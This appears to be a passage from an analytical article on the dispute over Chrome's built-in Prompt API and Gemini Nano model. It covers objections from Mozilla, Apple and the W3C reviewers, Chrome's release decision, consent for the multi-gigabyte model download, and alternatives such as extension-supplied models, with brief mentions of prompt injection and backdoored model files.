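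The browser can also set rules for a model it runs itself. Chrome, for example, requires a click and a secure connection. If a page runs its own model through WebGPU, the browser can't easily tell that work from a game's graphics.

In the discussion of Bogadi's notice, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team summed up the team's position as "The browser picks the model." Grant was open to showing developers the model's version, but worried that sites would check for a particular version instead of checking what the model can do. Many sites already treat visitors differently based on their browser's name.

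Denicola, the specification's former editor, compares built-in models to sensors and graphics processors, which operating systems provide and browsers make available to websites. Web standards usually follow once such technology has settled. Denicola was uneasy about waiting that long with AI, because the web might look very different in a few years.

### Prompts that fit only one model

Mozilla's main objection is that developers will tailor their prompts to the way Gemini Nano behaves. Jake Archibald, who wrote Mozilla's response, gives an example quoted on Hacker News. Archibald wanted a Gemini model to write announcements for a home automation system with a British voice. The model's first attempts sounded American. When the prompt mentioned the British voice, the model produced a bad imitation of British slang, so Archibald added instructions to tone it down. Another model might not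 need those instructions, and could overcorrect if given them.

If many sites did this, they would work best in Chrome. Archibald expects that this would put pressure on Mozilla and Apple to license Nano, according to a Register report reposted on kitty.ly. Google could also find it hard to improve its model without breaking sites that depend on the old one's quirks.

Denicola acknowledges the problem of sites that break when the model changes, writing, "That's not how the web is supposed to work." The Chrome team advises using schemas or choosing tasks, such as image captioning, where varied answers are acceptable. Schemas help with the form of an answer, but they can't fix its tone, which was Archibald's problem.

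Rick Byers, who helps decide which features Chromium adopts, compares differences between models to differences in browser speed. Most sites work despite differences in speed, and shared benchmarks encourage every browser maker to improve. Byers is also willing to let Chrome break sites that rely on one model's quirks. A manual evaluation by Microsoft's Edge team in the spring gives some support to this optimism, since its results were in line with Chrome's. But Edge has since changed models, and Chrome's switch from Nano 2 to Nano 3 during the trial affected few users.

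At a May meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla suggested that each browser download one of several models, so that no developer could count on a particular one. Grant liked the idea but wasn't sure how fully random selection would work.

This could also help security. An attacker who tailored malicious text to one model would reach only the users who had that model, although every assistant on those users' machines would still share the weakness. Honest developers would have to do more testing, and trackers could use the model as another feature to identify visitors. With four equally common models, a site that worked out which one a visitor had would gain two bits of information.

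### Google's usage policy

Chrome for Developers tells developers to acknowledge Google's Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy before they use the Prompt API. Archibald objects that the policy forbids some legal content, such as "disturbing" text, and that other web features might come with rules set by individual companies. A horror game's developer could then need one company's approval to use a feature in Chrome and another's to use it in Edge. It is unclear how Google would enforce the policy, since Google says prompts to the local model don't reach its servers.

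This objection is about who governs the web, and offering an open model with an ordinary open licence would largely resolve it. Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team said at the May meeting that open-weight models were on the team's roadmap.

Mozilla also disputed Google's description of web developers as "strongly positive" about the interface. Ott (2026) reports in *Lazy and Prompt* that Google's public request for expressions of interest got two responses in seven months, and that Google's satisfaction scores came from people who had signed up for the trial. Grant conceded that the team had "dropped the ball" on publishing feedback. Wasserman mentioned hackathons and two published case studies, but couldn't name other partners without their consent. Google had published little evidence of demand when it released the feature, though the demand may be real.

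Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's engine, also opposes the interface. Bogadi's notice listed the team's position as "No signal" on April 1, 2026, but Ott described it as explicitly opposed on May 7. MDN now warns developers that two browser makers oppose the interface, but it doesn't give their reasons. Apple's reasons may differ from Mozilla's.

### What the W3C reviewers concluded

Denicola asked the W3C's Technical Architecture Group for an early review in May 2025. According to the review's public record, the group's members disagreed from the start. One argued that the interface would spread each browser maker's own model through its market share. Another saw good uses for it, such as extracting information from emails, and would rather trust a local model than a remote one.

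Cáceres drafted the group's response. The minutes of August 11 remark that "It looks like ChatGPT wrote it". A week later, another reviewer warned that they had to justify their criticisms or Google would think they hadn't read the proposal. The comment they published on August 26 asked for five things:

- a minimum standard that every browser could be tested against
- a reliable way for sites to find out what a model can do
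- a threat model, with rules on keeping data and training on it
- an explanation of how the interface relates to other web features
- protection against misuse of visitors' computers

Two of the comment's quotations, about structured output and where the model runs, did not appear in the document it cited. The comment also wrongly treated structured output as optional. Denicola (2025) originally replied that the group, or the language model it had used, had not read the proposal "very carefully", but later softened the wording.

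Denicola also went too far in the reply by calling the idea of a retention policy "nonsensical" on the grounds that browsers retain no data. The draft rules, at least in their December 2025 form, allow a log that the model can't read.

The group reopened the review the same day and apologised on August 27. Its new assessment came on November 10, 2025, when Cáceres reported that the members could not reach consensus, encouraged further exploration and closed the review. In this comment, which was much more specific than the first, the group warned that weak models on cheap computers could widen the digital divide, and that the cost of licensing a good model might keep independent browsers from competing. The members disagreed about whether that second outcome would be reasonable. They also cautioned that JSON Schema, the format used to specify an answer's structure, has no formal standard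 and could give attackers new ways in.

In their November comment, the reviewers no longer asked for a threat model and did not mention prompt injection. Their earlier question was important but badly supported, and after withdrawing it they never asked a better version.

### How Chrome released it anyway

Bogadi's notice listed the W3C review as "Issues addressed", but Byers pointed out that 14 issues based on the review were still open and had drawn little comment. The Chrome team then sorted them and identified three that had to be fixed before release, which it had already dealt with. It had focused on problems that would be hard to correct later without breaking sites. For example, it renamed the misleading "quota" to "context window" and left out the numerical settings for randomness. It has since tested five named modes, from "deterministic" to "imaginative", which each browser can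 translate into settings for its own model.

Byers thought many of the other concerns were inherent risks that Google should accept and learn from after release. That approach is reasonable for an awkward name or a missing option, but it is riskier for compatibility, because developers may already depend on a model's behaviour by the time a problem is clear.

Three Chromium reviewers had approved the release by April 8. On April 30, Alex Russell of Microsoft apologised for raising concerns so late and asked Google to consider returning to a limited trial. Russell doubted that apps could rely on a model whose version might change at any time, especially for images and sound. Byers replied that an early release already included the feature and that nobody had been testing Chrome with it turned off. Microsoft turned the feature off for general use in Edge and continued its own trial.

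On May 22, Byers and the other people who approve Chromium's web features asked the Chrome team what it could deliver within three to six months. They wanted public tests of how well different models perform, a willingness to make breaking changes, a fully open-source implementation, and reports on what goes wrong when Google updates the model. All four requests concern compatibility or competition, not security.

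News coverage sometimes exaggerates the opposition. *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (Drecksler, 2026) counts the W3C group and Microsoft among the formal opponents, but the group had not agreed on a position, and Microsoft wanted more testing.

### Who agrees to the download?

In May, Ott wrote that Chrome had already put a 4 GB model on users' machines without asking, and would download it again if they removed it. Google's documentation, last updated on November 12, 2026, describes a download that starts when a site or extension first calls `create()`. It lists hardware checks but does not mention asking the user.

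Google also states that Chrome does not automatically re-download a deleted model. This may make little difference, because the next site that calls `create()` can start a new download. According to Drecksler, turning off local AI in Chrome's System settings prevents this.

Updates don't require consent either. Each one is a complete new copy of the model, because Google considers it too slow to compute and apply the differences between versions. If Google updated a 4 GB model monthly, a user would download about 48 GB a year. The requirement for an unmetered connection should address one of the W3C reviewers' worries by protecting people with limited mobile data. Chrome may delete the model if nothing has used it for 30 days.

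Chrome also doesn't ask the user before a site uses the installed model, and according to TrendAI, it shows no indicator while the site is using it. A visitor whose computer's fan speeds up on the shop's page can't easily tell whether the page is running the model.

| Who decides | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | Local AI setting in Chrome | Turns off the model and stops further downloads |
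| Administrator | `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` | Can prevent the download and make the Prompt API unavailable; Chrome deletes an installed model |
| Administrator | `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` | Can block the interfaces but leave Chrome's own local AI features working |
| Website | `language-model` permissions policy | Can block the interface on its own pages or in frames |

These controls are rather coarse. An employer who used the second policy to stop the shop's page from using the model would also disable the mail assistant, because both use the same interface. Google's page on model management describes no similar choice for home users, who might want Chrome's local scam warnings without letting websites use the model.

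The W3C reviewers wanted browsers to ask users before downloading a model and to show them how much disk space would remain. This prompt would not cover later use of the model by other sites. Permission given for the first site would effectively apply to all of them, so users would need a separate way to refuse individual sites.

Other browsers show that asking users is practical. *Opera Brings On-Device AI to Websites and Extensions on Mac* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Opera is testing a local model for websites and extensions on Macs with Apple processors, and that users have to opt in to the download. In *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, Mozilla presents choice about AI features as a principle for Firefox.

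### Letting an extension supply the model

Mozilla thinks the idea needs more real-world use before it becomes a standard. It has proposed an extension that gives websites a similar interface but lets their developers specify the model, according to daily.dev's summary. A developer could then test prompts on one model and use that model in any browser that supports the extension.

AiBrow already works much like this. A site can ask for a particular version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, for example, and the extension downloads it if necessary and makes it available to every site. The chair of the May meeting, Anssi Kostiainen, saw a risk of tracking in this design, but also ways to reduce it. If a site could check whether each of ten models was present, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. That is up to ten bits of information, compared with at most two bits from Chrome's single model.

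Grant called model selection by websites a "non-starter" because of the fingerprinting risk, and also objected to the disk space that several models would take up. The fingerprinting argument is sound if sites can see which models are installed, but weaker if the browser or extension hides this until the user grants access. Web Models API proposes such permissions, which users could see and revoke for each site and model.

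| | Chrome's Prompt API | AiBrow | Web Models API proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model | The browser maker | The site's developer, if they name one | The site's developer |
| When the user agrees | No question before a download or a site's use | At least when installing the extension | For each site and model |
| Who handles the prompts | The browser | The extension | The browser |

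An extension would limit the risk to people who chose to install it, which is an advantage for an experiment. But a user who distrusts Google's model would have to trust the extension's developer with much the same power over prompts, and with access to the pages the extension serves. That developer may also have fewer people checking the code.

Letting developers name any model file on the internet creates a further risk, because the file can contain a backdoor or exploit an error in the program that loads it, as the faulty files did in Ollama. A fixed catalogue of checked models would reduce that risk but would not prevent prompt injection, and whoever ran the catalogue would again decide which models sites could use.

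Mozilla's proposal therefore addresses Mozilla's own objections better than it addresses the security problems. It would give developers predictable behaviour, let them avoid Google's policy, and test demand without committing every browser to a standard.

### Security doesn't settle the dispute

If Google replaced Gemini Nano with an open model that any browser could use, and dropped its usage policy, smaller browsers could compete more easily and their users would get more consistent answers. But an online shop could still run the model on a visitor's machine without asking. If Google instead kept Nano and required the user's permission for each site, visitors could refuse the shop, but developers would still write their prompts for Nano.

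On security alone, the case for asking users first is stronger than the case for keeping the model away from websites entirely. The interface gives the shop's page no access to the mail assistant's session or to other tabs, and the page could already run a smaller model through WebGPU. Since Chrome's release, though, any site can use several gigabytes of software that the visitor may not know is there. A permission for each site, off by default, would keep the savings from sharing one copy. Some users would approve every request out of habit, and honest sites would lose visitors who didn't understand the question. But users could refuse a request without giving up every other feature that uses the model.
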